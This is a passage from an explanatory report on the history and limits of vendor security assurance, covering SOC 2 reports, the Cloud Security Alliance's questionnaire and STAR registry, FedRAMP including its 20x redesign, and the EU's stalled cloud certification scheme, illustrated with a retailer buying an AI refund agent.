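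ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), written for IT auditors, describes how SAS 70 reports acquired a second use when data centres and cloud companies found that the reports reassured prospective customers, who worried most about security. Many large companies posted theirs online as a "seal of approval". Customers began to want the reports for other purposes. For example, a hospital that had outsourced its pharmacy needed assurance about patient privacy.

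SAS 70 explicitly covered only controls over financial reporting. It also had no standard set of controls. The vendor's management chose which ones the auditor would examine, and the rules forbade the auditor from choosing. A data centre with poor backups could therefore leave backups out of the audit and still show customers a favourable report.

According to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the research firm Gartner called the widespread misuse of SAS 70 "deceptive and harmful" in 2010. The AICPA's account was less critical. Halterman, who chaired its task force on the subject, wrote in *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) that vendors' customers had often asked for SAS 70 reports on controls unrelated to financial reporting. Halterman treated this as an unmet need and an opportunity for accountants to sell a new service.

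Buyers kept asking for SAS 70 reports because they knew the name, even though the AICPA had already created alternatives. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025) lists WebTrust, a set of criteria for online commerce from 1997, and SysTrust, a set for reliable systems from 1999. The AICPA merged the two in 2003. Vendors therefore had suitable criteria, but according to Halterman they lacked a "consistent and well-recognized" way to report on them.

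### Three reports in place of one

In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 reports on vendors with three types of Service Organization Control (SOC) reports. It later renamed them System and Organization Controls.

| Report | Subject | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that matter to customers' financial statements | The vendor, its customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Customers, regulators and others who know enough to interpret it |
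| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2, in a short report without the detailed tests | Anyone |

SOC 1 took over SAS 70's original job, and SOC 2 reused the criteria that the AICPA had developed from WebTrust and SysTrust. The AICPA intended SOC 3 for publicity, since vendors could post it freely on their websites. Vendors advertised their SOC 2 reports anyway, often as certifications. Boritz and colleagues were still pointing out in 2025 that SOC 2 is not a certification.

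### How an examination works

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent wants a SOC 2 report. The examination has five steps.

1. **Scope.** The vendor decides which of its services the report will cover and which of the five subjects to include. It also chooses between a Type I report, on the design of its controls at one date, and a Type II report, which also covers whether they worked over a period. In 2011 the AICPA set no minimum period, as long as the accountant had enough time to form an opinion.
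2. **Description.** The vendor describes the system, including its software, equipment, staff, procedures and data. Management signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitable.
3. **Criteria and controls.** Each subject comes with criteria from the AICPA. The vendor lists the controls it uses to meet them. For one examination of its cloud business, Amazon identified 92, according to Schoenfeld (2020), in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*.
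4. **Testing.** The accountant considers whether the controls could meet the criteria if they worked as designed. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they did work, for instance by asking for proof that a person approved a sample of refunds above $200.
5. **Opinion and results.** The accountant gives an opinion on the description and the controls. A Type II report also lists the tests and their results, including any exceptions, meaning cases in which a control failed.

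A report with a clean opinion can still list exceptions. If one refund in the sample had no approval, the accountant would record it and judge whether it was serious enough to change the opinion. A retailer that reads only the clean opinion would miss the exception.

Sampling can also miss a problem. If the vendor skipped approval for one in twenty large refunds, a random sample of 25 would include none of the unapproved ones about 28% of the time. A sample of 60 would miss them about 5% of the time.

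### Why two clean reports can differ

The vendor makes most of the choices in the first three steps. Two vendors of refund agents could both have clean Type II reports and have proved quite different things:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | The agent and its connection to the payment system | The website where customers view reports |
| Subjects | Security and processing integrity | Security |
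| Period | Twelve months | Three months |
| AI model | Runs on the vendor's own servers, within the scope | Another company runs it, outside the scope |

Vendor B can leave the company that runs its model out of its SOC 2 report. According to the Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022), a vendor that relies on a subcontractor can either include the subcontractor's services or "carve out" them. Many agent vendors would probably carve out the model's developer, because they could not include it without its cooperation.

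Which subjects the report covers matters just as much. Processing integrity concerns whether a system does its work completely and accurately, so it comes closest to the retailer's question about how often the agent pays the wrong people. A report on security alone would not cover that.

Even two reports with the same scope can list different controls. Vendor A might require a manager to approve every large refund, while Vendor B checks a log each night. An accountant could accept either as meeting the same criterion. PCI DSS is much more prescriptive. The AICPA's looser approach suits vendors that face different risks, but it also lets them present themselves too favorably. Zeltser notes that vendors have an incentive to leave out their weakest processes and to pick a period that avoids known problems, and advises buyers to ask which systems the report excludes.

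### From new product to condition of sale

SOC 2 gained early support in February 2013 from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit coalition whose members included Google and Microsoft. The Alliance concluded that a Type II report, supplemented by its own list of cloud controls, would probably meet the needs of most cloud users. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Cloud Security Alliance endorses AICPA SOC report* (2013), one of its reasons was that the new format closely resembled SAS 70, which would help the market accept it.

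The endorsement is weaker evidence of buyer demand than it may seem. In *CSA Drafts New SOC Position Paper*, Agcaoili and Barton (2013) thanked twelve people for their work on it. Nine of them worked for the AICPA or for accounting and compliance firms, which stood to gain if more vendors bought SOC 2 reports.

Demand for SOC reports took longer to build. In June 2016, Bourke's *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* was still introducing accountants to the reports, which were getting more attention as cloud use grew. The Journal of Accountancy's *New opportunities for firms in SOC reporting* (2019) called the service "relatively new". A year later, Schoenfeld wrote that no legislation explicitly required a SOC audit, but that a company without one could lose sales contracts.

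The AICPA has surveyed more than 400 accounting firms about this market. Its *SOC survey results point to the value of SOC 1 and 2* (2023) described a rise of almost 50%, apparently in SOC 2 work, and attributed it to growing awareness of IT security at outside suppliers. In *The Rise of SOC 2*, the audit firm Schellman reported that 90% of respondents to its survey were undergoing or planning a SOC 2 examination. People who answer an auditor's survey about audits are probably more likely than most to want one, so the true share may be much lower.

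By 2025 some buyers were using SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a vendor, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits*. Zeltser considers SOC 2 a baseline for anyone selling cloud software to large companies, and says having a report no longer distinguishes a vendor. If so, a vendor loses sales without a report but gains little from an especially thorough one. It therefore has good reason to buy the cheapest report its customers will accept.

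### Automation as a business

Start-ups could not easily afford the early reports. Zeltser credits automation tools such as Vanta and Drata with making SOC 2 accessible to smaller companies. The tools connect to a vendor's systems and collect the evidence in one dashboard, so the vendor no longer has to send its accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. By February 2026, dozens of companies sold such tools, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*.

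The best cost figures come from large companies. Schoenfeld found that SOC audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees at S&P 500 companies, enough to pay for 3,000 hours of work at an assumed $300 an hour. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018. These sums can cover several reports, including both SOC 1 and SOC 2, so they are a poor guide to what a start-up would have paid for one.

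Sellers of automation tools now promise results in weeks or hours. Their tools can shorten the work of collecting evidence, but they can't shorten the six months of operation that a Type II report might cover. A vendor that wants a report within weeks has to accept a Type I report or a very short Type II period, unless it already has months of records for an accountant to test.

Low fees limit the testing too. Suppose an accounting firm charges a start-up $10,000 to examine 50 controls. At Schoenfeld's hourly rate, the fee would cover 33 hours, or about 40 minutes per control, with no time left for planning or writing the report. With automation, 40 minutes might be enough to test a setting that software can read. Automation would help less with a control that depends on people, such as whether a manager actually considers a refund before approving it.

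Most of the tool companies are not accounting firms and can't sign SOC 2 reports. Some have built networks of accountants, often small firms, and refer clients to them. An accountant in such a network depends on the tool company for business while judging evidence the tool collected. In the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (April 2026), the AICPA warned members about contracts that give a tool provider influence over their judgement or their access to evidence.

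Accountants at established firms complain that some reports are identical except for the client's logo. Those firms lose business to cheaper competitors, so they have a motive to complain. The tool companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Critics have since made more serious allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up.

In response to the complaint about templates, the AICPA changed its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect one another's work. A copied report may look fine on its own, so reading one file often isn't enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance from May 2026. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five of the firm's SOC 2 examinations. Identical risk assessments and tests would suggest that the firm had not tailored its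 work to each client. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting 1 June. However, Zeltser knew of no firm that had been disciplined for a lax examination.

### The 2026 proposals

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed revising the SOC 2 criteria by merging overlapping ones, dropping unnecessary ones and adding others. The last full revision began with a draft in September 2016, according to IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria* (2017), years before companies sold agents like the one in the refund example.

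Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists seven AI-related subjects in the draft:

- AI governance
- model monitoring
- prompt manipulation, which would include prompt injection
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decision-making

All seven appear as new "points of focus", which are considerations that help vendors and accountants apply a criterion but carry less weight than the criteria. When the AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022, it stressed that a vendor need not meet every one, as EY (2022) explained. If that rule stays, a vendor will have to consider whether prompt manipulation is relevant to its service, but could get a clean report without a specific control against it.

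An accountant might confirm that a control against prompt manipulation, such as a filter for suspicious text, ran every day of the period. The retailer would also want to know how many attacks got past the filter, but an examination of controls need not measure that.

The AICPA will accept comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt them sooner. A vendor that waited for that date and then chose a twelve-month period would probably have no report to show customers until early 2029.

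On 17 November 2026 the AICPA also asked for comments on the criteria that vendors follow when they describe their systems. O'Bannon's (2026) summary, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, does not mention AI. The system description still matters for agents, because a buyer would look there to find out which model an agent uses and who runs it. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the system description among the parts of a SOC report that a vendor's use of AI may affect.

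Besides revising SOC 2 as part of its work on AI, the AICPA has launched a separate AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

### The five milestones

SOC 2 took roughly nine years to become something large buyers expected, compared with less than three for PCI DSS among the largest US merchants. The SOC 2 figure is approximate because no one set a deadline.

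The first failure is harder to date because vendors share SOC 2 reports only with selected readers, so outsiders often can't tell whether a breached system was within the report's scope. In 2025 Boritz and colleagues still listed security incidents at companies with SOC 2 reports as an opportunity for research. SCH Group's *How To Choose A SOC 2 Auditor You Can Trust* describes a malware attack on an AI start-up that had a SOC 2 report from what it calls an "audit mill". SCH Group does not name the start-up, and there may well have been earlier cases.

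| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2000s, with open criticism by 2010 | Vendors and buyers used SAS 70 reports as proof of security |
| First published version | 2011 | The AICPA introduced SOC 2 |
| First independent assessment | Probably 2011 or soon after; no exact date | Accountants began issuing SOC 2 reports |
| Default demand by large buyers | By about 2020; no exact date | Vendors without a SOC report risked losing contracts |
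| First publicised failure | No reliable date | Confidential reports make it hard to link a breach to a system that had passed |

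## The Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire and registry

When the AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011, cloud buyers could already download a questionnaire written for them. The Cloud Security Alliance, which later endorsed SOC 2, announced its formation on 31 March 2009. According to the Alliance's *All Articles*, a dated list of its announcements, it released a catalogue of controls called the Cloud Controls Matrix in April 2010. The Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) followed on 12 October that year. In 2011 the Alliance added a registry where providers could post their answers publicly.

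Before that, a buyer had to contact each cloud provider, sometimes sign a confidentiality agreement, and then put the providers' different documents into common terms to compare them. Dark Reading's *Vetting The Security Of Cloud Service Providers* (2012) reported that most providers would not let most customers audit them. A Microsoft executive said that thousands of customer audits would be impractical and might compromise security.

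### From a control to a question

The Matrix lists what a cloud provider should do, and the CAIQ has one or more yes-or-no questions for each control. For example, control STA-04 requires a provider to set out which controls apply to its service and who is responsible for each. The CAIQ asks, in effect, whether the provider has done this.

Since version 4, the form has also had a column where the provider assigns responsibility for each control. *CAIQ v4 Released* (Catteddu, 2021) lists five choices: the provider, the customer, an outside supplier, the provider and customer together, or the provider and supplier together. If the refund agent's vendor rents its servers from a cloud company, it would answer a question about data-centre security by marking the control as outsourced. The cloud company would have to operate the control, but the vendor remains accountable to the retailer.

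Buyers and providers had long disagreed about who was responsible for security. Dark Reading cites a 2011 survey in which 69% of providers held their customers responsible, while only 35% of customers thought they needed to worry about it. The Alliance added the column about ten years later.

Eddy (2011) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches Trust and Assurance Registry* that the questionnaire had over 140 questions. It had grown to 310 by version 3.1, and the Alliance cut that to 261 with version 4 in June 2021. The Alliance had also released CAIQ-Lite in March 2019, which covered every subject in the original with 73 questions. Reavis, the Alliance's chief executive, said in *CSA and Whistic Unveil Streamlined Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2019) that people had wanted a less demanding version since the first release.

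The questionnaire may be growing again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026) has 207 controls. Qvalia, a vendor that uses this version, says its listing covers 283 controls, but 283 is probably the number of questions.

### A slow start for the registry

The Alliance announced the Security, Trust and Assurance Registry (STAR) in August 2011. By November, Google, Verizon, Intel, McAfee, Microsoft and Savvis had agreed to take part. Computerworld's *Google, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon among new cloud security registry members* (2011) also reported that eBay was requiring all its cloud vendors to submit entries and that the student lender Sallie Mae planned to look for them.

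Four months later the registry had three entries. Computerworld's *Cloud security registry slow to catch on* (2012) names the providers as Microsoft, the email company Mimecast and the security company Solutionary. eBay's requirement can't have had much effect yet, unless eBay used very few cloud providers.

Providers had reasons to wait. Some already published security information on their own websites or held other certificates, and providers also worried about helping attackers. Solutionary disclosed that it used encryption and had hardened its devices, but left out the hardening methods and invited customers to ask for more. A Gartner analyst told Computerworld that buyers would learn little about the market from only three to five providers. Early entrants therefore filled in the form before many buyers had a reason to consult the registry.

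By August 2012 the registry listed about a dozen providers, including Amazon. According to InfoQ's *Amazon Registers AWS with CSA STAR* (2012), smaller providers had the most to gain, because they could present their security on the same terms as large ones. A provider could also refer a new customer to its published answers instead of filling out another questionnaire.

Most later figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance, which has an interest in making the registry look successful. Its *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone* (2020) described the registry as "a mandate for enterprise users". If most large companies had required a listing, the registry would probably have held more than 1,000 services after nine years. The Alliance's *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Notable Landmark* (2021) repeated the claim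 when the count reached 1,500.

The newest figures count assessments, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluate the Security of Your Cloud Service Provider* (2024) and Reavis's *Valid-AI-ted* (2025). One company can have several assessments. Atlassian's *Vendor Security & Risk Responses*, for instance, offers ten completed CAIQs for different products.

| Date | Entries in the registry | Source of the count |
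|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 3 providers | Computerworld |
| August 2012 | About 12 providers | InfoQ |
| March 2019 | Over 500 cloud offerings | Cloud Security Alliance |
| September 2020 | 1,000 cloud services | Cloud Security Alliance |
| November 2021 | 1,500 cloud services | Cloud Security Alliance |
| April 2024 | Over 2,000 assessments | Cloud Security Alliance |
| June 2025 | Over 4,000 assessments | Reavis |

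### From self-assessment to outside audit

A Level 1 entry is a self-assessment. Competitors and former employees can read the published answers as well as customers, which may discourage some false claims. But the answers may not bind the provider. Atlassian warns that its questionnaire responses have not been independently tested, that customers should not treat them as contractual, and that they may change.

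For Level 2, an outside assessor checks the provider. The Alliance and BSI, a British standards and certification company, expected to offer this in the first half of 2013, according to Dark Reading's *Industry initiative offers cloud providers a trusted global certification scheme*. HP and the hosting company Pulsant were the first to pass. They had to meet ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and BSI also scored them against the Matrix. In Data Centre Solutions' *BSI certifies first two companies to CSA STAR Certification*, Pulsant's head of compliance said the audit gave the certificate "infinitely more weight" than a self-assessment. Pulsant had reason to praise a certificate it had just earned, but the contrast with Atlassian's warning supports the claim that an outside audit carries more weight.

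A provider can now reach Level 2 in three ways, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing*. It can extend an ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 examination to cover the Matrix, or use a separate scheme for Greater China. The first two build on an audit the provider may already be paying for. The SOC 2 route also addresses a weakness of ordinary SOC 2 examinations, because the accountant has to consider the Alliance's controls as well as those the provider chose.

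The original plan had a third level based on continuous monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* now describes two levels. In 2025, Reavis still presented continuously updated evidence as a goal.

The Alliance has tried to improve the self-assessments. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that their quality varied and that buyers often had to interpret them. In June 2025 the Alliance launched Valid-AI-ted, which uses AI to score a provider's answers and suggest improvements. A provider that passes gets a badge on its listing. Alliance members can submit as often as they like, and others can resubmit ten times. Because providers can revise their answers and resubmit, the badge is better evidence that the answers are complete than that they are true.

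The Alliance also has a version of the programme for AI services, and since July 2026 listed companies have been able to display AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*).

### Rival forms

In September 2016, nearly six years after the CAIQ appeared, Uber, Airbnb, Atlassian, Docker, Dropbox, GoDaddy, Palantir, Square and Twitter founded the Vendor Security Alliance to create another common questionnaire. Baylor, the alliance's founder and Uber's head of compliance, complained in VentureBeat's *Uber, Square, Airbnb, and others form cybersecurity coalition for vetting vendors* (2016) that every company had its own way of checking vendors.

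Baylor told FedScoop that the founders' experts had spent 20 hours drawing up the questions, after looking at existing frameworks and "many, many questionnaires". They planned to revise the form every year. Whistic (2017), the company chosen to run the group's assessments, said more than 10,000 companies had downloaded the form by November 2017, though a download doesn't show that a buyer accepted the completed form.

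It is unclear how long the form stayed in wide use. Whistic later helped write CAIQ-Lite, and Atlassian now gives customers completed CAIQs even though it helped found the Vendor Security Alliance. Dropbox, another founder, found that some vendors tried to bluff their way through questionnaires. Its *Towards better vendor security assessments* recommended putting security requirements in the contract instead.

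Universities worked with the higher-education organisations EDUCAUSE, Internet2 and REN-ISAC to publish their own form, the Higher Education Cloud Vendor Assessment Tool (HECVAT), in October 2016. Grama, Milford and Lewis (2017), in *Higher Education Cloud Vendor Assessment Tool*, explain that none of the many existing questionnaires covered everything universities needed in enough detail. The drafters merged forms from Carnegie Mellon and Indiana University, added questions from other institutions and compared the result with the CAIQ. The final form had 284 questions, some of which applied only to certain vendors, such as 32 on health data and 12 on payment cards.

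The HECVAT is now in its fourth version, with questions on privacy and AI, and EDUCAUSE describes it as widely adopted across higher education. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* says the organisers retired a shared index of completed forms on 31 July 2025, after many of the forms had become outdated. Vendors should update their answers at least once a year, but a vendor that has already made a sale has little reason to do so. STAR entries, by contrast, expire, which gives providers a reason to renew them.

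A third group, which included Google, Salesforce, Okta and Slack, released a much shorter checklist of basic controls, the Minimum Viable Secure Product, in October 2021. It gave buyers a minimum to demand of any vendor, but it is hard to tell how many buyers used it in place of a longer questionnaire.

### Why buyers kept their own questions

Completing several shared forms is inconvenient, but it takes vendors less work than completing a separate form for each buyer. Suppose a vendor has 60 customers and each sends its own questionnaire. The vendor completes 60. If 45 customers instead accept one of three shared forms and the other 15 insist on their own, it completes 18. Merging the three shared forms into one would then save only two questionnaires, while persuading the 15 holdouts to accept a shared form would save 15.

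Some buyers do accept substitutes. EDUCAUSE says many institutions will consider a CAIQ in place of a HECVAT, and most will accept a recent SOC 2 Type II report. Qvalia tells potential customers that its STAR listing means "one less custom questionnaire". Much of the evidence that substitutes reduce paperwork comes from organisations promoting the forms or vendors promoting their listings, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

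When the Cloud Security Alliance (2010) released the CAIQ, it said customers could tailor the questions to the evidence they needed. A hospital might add questions about patient records, and a retailer buying an AI agent to handle refunds would want to ask about payment limits.

A yes-or-no answer can also be too vague. Suppose a vendor requires human approval for refunds above $200, but only during office hours. It could answer "yes" to a general question about human approval, and the retailer would have to ask about nights and weekends. The problem is worse when a provider leaves details out of its public answers because they might help an attacker, as Solutionary did.

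Finally, if a provider says its public answers are not contractual, a buyer who wants the important ones to be binding has to ask for them again in the contract. As with the banks' SIG, the buyer also remains responsible for deciding whether the provider's security is good enough for its own use.

### The five milestones

The Alliance took about 18 months from its formation to publish the CAIQ, slightly less than the banks took to publish their first documents. Independent assessment followed at least two years later.

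| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2009–2010 | Cloud buyers struggled to see and compare providers' security |
| First published version | 12 October 2010 | The Alliance released CAIQ 1.0; it announced the registry in August 2011 |
| First independent assessment | Probably 2013 or 2014; no exact date | BSI certified HP and Pulsant |
| Default demand by large buyers | 2011 for eBay; no clear date for the wider market | eBay required entries from its cloud vendors, and by 2020 the Alliance was calling the registry a mandate |
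| First publicised failure | No reliable date | A breach could discredit a Level 2 pass, but Level 1 has no pass to discredit |

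## FedRAMP and government purchasing of cloud services

On 8 December 2011, a US government memorandum set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that one security review of a cloud service could serve many agencies. The memorandum was an order to agencies, whereas the groups behind the cloud questionnaires could only ask other buyers to accept their forms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, runs the programme.

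A year earlier the White House budget office, OMB, had told agencies to use cloud services where feasible. Each agency approved the security of its own systems, so cloud providers faced duplicate reviews, as the banks' vendors had. VanRoekel (2011), in *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, described two years of preparation and set deadlines for the remaining steps. *FedRAMP security requirements benchmark IT reform* (2012) announced that the council of agency information officers had released FedRAMP's security controls on 6 January 2012, a day early. FedRAMP opened that June.

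### One review, many approvals

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has examined the programme twice. The original process, as GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes it, comes down to five steps:

1. **Baseline controls.** FedRAMP selects controls from a catalogue by the standards agency NIST. The list depends on whether a security failure would do limited, serious or severe harm. About three quarters of agency approvals are at the middle level, called "moderate".
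2. **Independent assessment.** The provider writes a security plan and hires an assessor, who tests the controls and reports any weaknesses.
3. **First approval.** A joint board from GSA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security could approve the service. Otherwise the provider had to find an agency to sponsor it, and FedRAMP's office checked the evidence after the agency approved it.
4. **Reuse.** Other agencies read the same evidence and decide whether to approve the service for themselves.
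5. **Continuous monitoring.** The provider tracks and fixes weaknesses, and assessors return periodically to test the controls again.

Assessors needed accreditation to work on applications to FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board. The board's approval was provisional, and an official at each agency still had to sign a letter authorising the service's use at that agency.

### Approvals by year

FedRAMP grew slowly. It had one approved provider in 2012 (GSA, 2021) and averaged fewer than 50 approvals a year in the five years to July 2024 (FedRAMP, 2025). The table's figures come from Executive Gov's *FedRAMP reported increase in reused cloud security packages in FY 2021* for fiscal 2021, Bloomberg Law's *Federal Cloud Approvals Surge With Contractor-Friendly Tool* (2022) for fiscal 2022, and FedRAMP (2023) for April 2023. The fiscal year ends on 30 September.

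| Period | New approvals | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 1 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 45 | 239 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 76 | Not published with the yearly count |
| April 2023 | – | 300 |
| Fiscal 2024 | Fewer than 57 | Just over 350 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 144 | Not published with the yearly count |

These figures are slightly inconsistent. Adding 76 approvals to 239 gives 315, but FedRAMP celebrated its 300th service almost seven months later. Some services may have left the programme, or the two counts may follow different rules.

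The figure for fiscal 2024 comes from TechRadar's *The US Government is signing a whole load of cloud computing contracts*, which reported that the 114 approvals part-way through fiscal 2025 were more than double the previous year's total. TechRadar credited the surge to FedRAMP 20x, a redesign that began in March 2025, but only 13 of the year's 144 approvals used the new process. FedRAMP (2025) explained in its review of the year that it had moved nearly all its staff onto a backlog of almost 90 services. Its board also changed the final review to make sure that agencies had the information they needed, instead of trying to eliminate all risk, so some of the extra speed probably came from checking less.

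### Time and cost

The average FedRAMP approval took six months in late 2018 and early 2019, according to a study by the security firm Coalfire, which Brody summarised in *Coalfire Report*. By late 2024, a new provider that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years, and the final review alone was taking more than a year.

FedRAMP cut its review time to under 30 days in 2025 and was still beating that target in December (FedRAMP, 2025). The count starts when FedRAMP receives the provider's evidence, so it excludes the time it takes to find a sponsor, change the product and have an assessor test it.

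Eight providers told GAO what they had spent on approvals between 2020 and 2022. Their estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates vary partly because the providers counted different costs. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor's fees, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

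Sponsoring agencies mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored, or roughly $10 million in total.

### Why agencies held back

Suppose five agencies want the same service. If each did a full review for $380,000, the government would spend $1.9 million. If one sponsored the service and each of the others spent $50,000 checking the evidence, the total would be $580,000. The government would save $1.32 million, but the sponsor would save nothing. Any agency that could wait would save $330,000 by letting another go first.

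Four cloud providers told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, because agencies that wanted their service did not want the work of approving it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

Agencies reused one another's approvals, though not automatically. The 24 largest agencies held 390 authorisations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. The last figure is an average of about five per approved service, including the sponsoring agency's own.

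An agency had two good reasons to repeat some of the security review. Like a bank, it remained responsible for its data no matter who did the first review. It also had to put its own controls in place. For example, a provider can offer two-factor login, but the agency may have to switch it on.

Agencies didn't always document their share of the security controls well. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (December 2019) examined ten systems at four agencies and found complete summaries of the control tests for only three of the systems. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, had left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems. An official reading another agency's approval therefore had some reason to check the system again. Congress tried to encourage reuse of assessments in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, which required agencies to presume that an existing assessment was adequate.

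OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP by June 2014, but 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO that they used cloud services that it hadn't approved. One agency had 90 such services, and the other 14 had 157 between them. Officials said that no approved provider met their needs, or that approval cost providers too much or took too long. OMB wasn't tracking these services, so an agency risked little by ignoring the rule. Nine agencies still reported using unapproved services in early fiscal 2023.

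### What 20x replaces

Under the traditional process, a provider described each control in writing and an assessor tested it. FedRAMP 20x replaces much of the written description with "Key Security Indicators", which are measurable security results that software can often check. For example, a provider might show that its staff use two-factor login by supplying a daily count of accounts with and without it.

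Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) described the redesign as replacing annual assessments with more automation. The difference could be large for settings that software can read. If a provider's two-factor rule lapsed for ten days a year, an assessor visiting on one random day would have less than a 3% chance of catching it, while a daily check would find it within a day.

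Software can also test some of what people do. In 2025, FedRAMP sent providers messages about an emergency security directive, and many never got through because the providers had neglected their inboxes. FedRAMP now sends test messages and requires providers to respond (FedRAMP, 2026). Testing whether a security team makes good decisions after reading a message would be harder to automate.

The new process also no longer requires a sponsor. In the first pilot, the largest group of applicants sold compliance software, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. None of the participants wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2. But in January 2026 FedRAMP proposed a temporary route to its lowest level for providers with a SOC 2 Type II report or a similar assessment, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process*.

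Providers can also change their products more freely. A software trade group complained in 2023 that FedRAMP took 4 to 12 months to approve a significant change. A vendor that updates its AI model every few months could hardly operate with such delays. Under a rule developed for 20x, the provider notifies its customers instead of waiting for permission, so each agency has to judge for itself whether an update matters.

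### Priority for AI services

FedRAMP published criteria for giving AI services priority in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to its priority list on 2 September. The second pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, was open to AI services with priority, providers that had passed the first pilot, and a few kinds of compliance tool. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying applications and granted the first approvals on 6 March (FedRAMP, 2026).

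FedRAMP had planned to open 20x to everyone by the end of March 2026, but a long government shutdown delayed the work. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the opening on 25 June. By then FedRAMP was calling its approvals "certifications" and had replaced its impact levels with classes.

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, earned the first full Class C certification in the autumn. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gave these counts for early November:

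| Class | Closest earlier level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | 7 | None reported |
| B | Low | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 (Perplexity) | 14, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | 0 | None reported |

Nearly 100 more products had started the FedRAMP process, including some from Anthropic. AI companies have benefited from the program's priority list, but its security indicators, like a SOC 2 report that covers only security, don't measure how often an agent makes mistakes.

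It is also hard to tell whether 20x has increased reuse. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot products widely but that it lacks the data to show this. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse figures.

### Doubts about what an approval proves

*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) investigates how one of Microsoft's largest government cloud products won approval. In 2024 federal reviewers complained that the product lacked proper security documentation. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between its servers, and the reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. FedRAMP approved it anyway. An agency would have been wrong to take the approval to mean that reviewers had found the product secure, though the case does not prove that it was insecure.

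Monitoring after approval has also been uneven. In June 2026, GAO made 12 recommendations on cloud security. It urged the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

### Europe's unfinished scheme

The European Union has spent longer trying to start a cloud certification scheme than the United States spent writing FedRAMP's first rules. In 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to draft what became the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). ENISA published a draft in December 2020 with three levels, called basic, substantial and high. Every member state would recognise the certificates, so providers would not need a separate one for each country.

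Governments then disagreed over sovereignty. France wanted to reserve the highest level for providers that foreign governments could not compel to hand over data. Later drafts would have required such providers to have their headquarters in the EU. American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad, so the rule would have kept Amazon, Microsoft and Google from reaching that level on their own. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that it would reduce choice and amount to protectionism.

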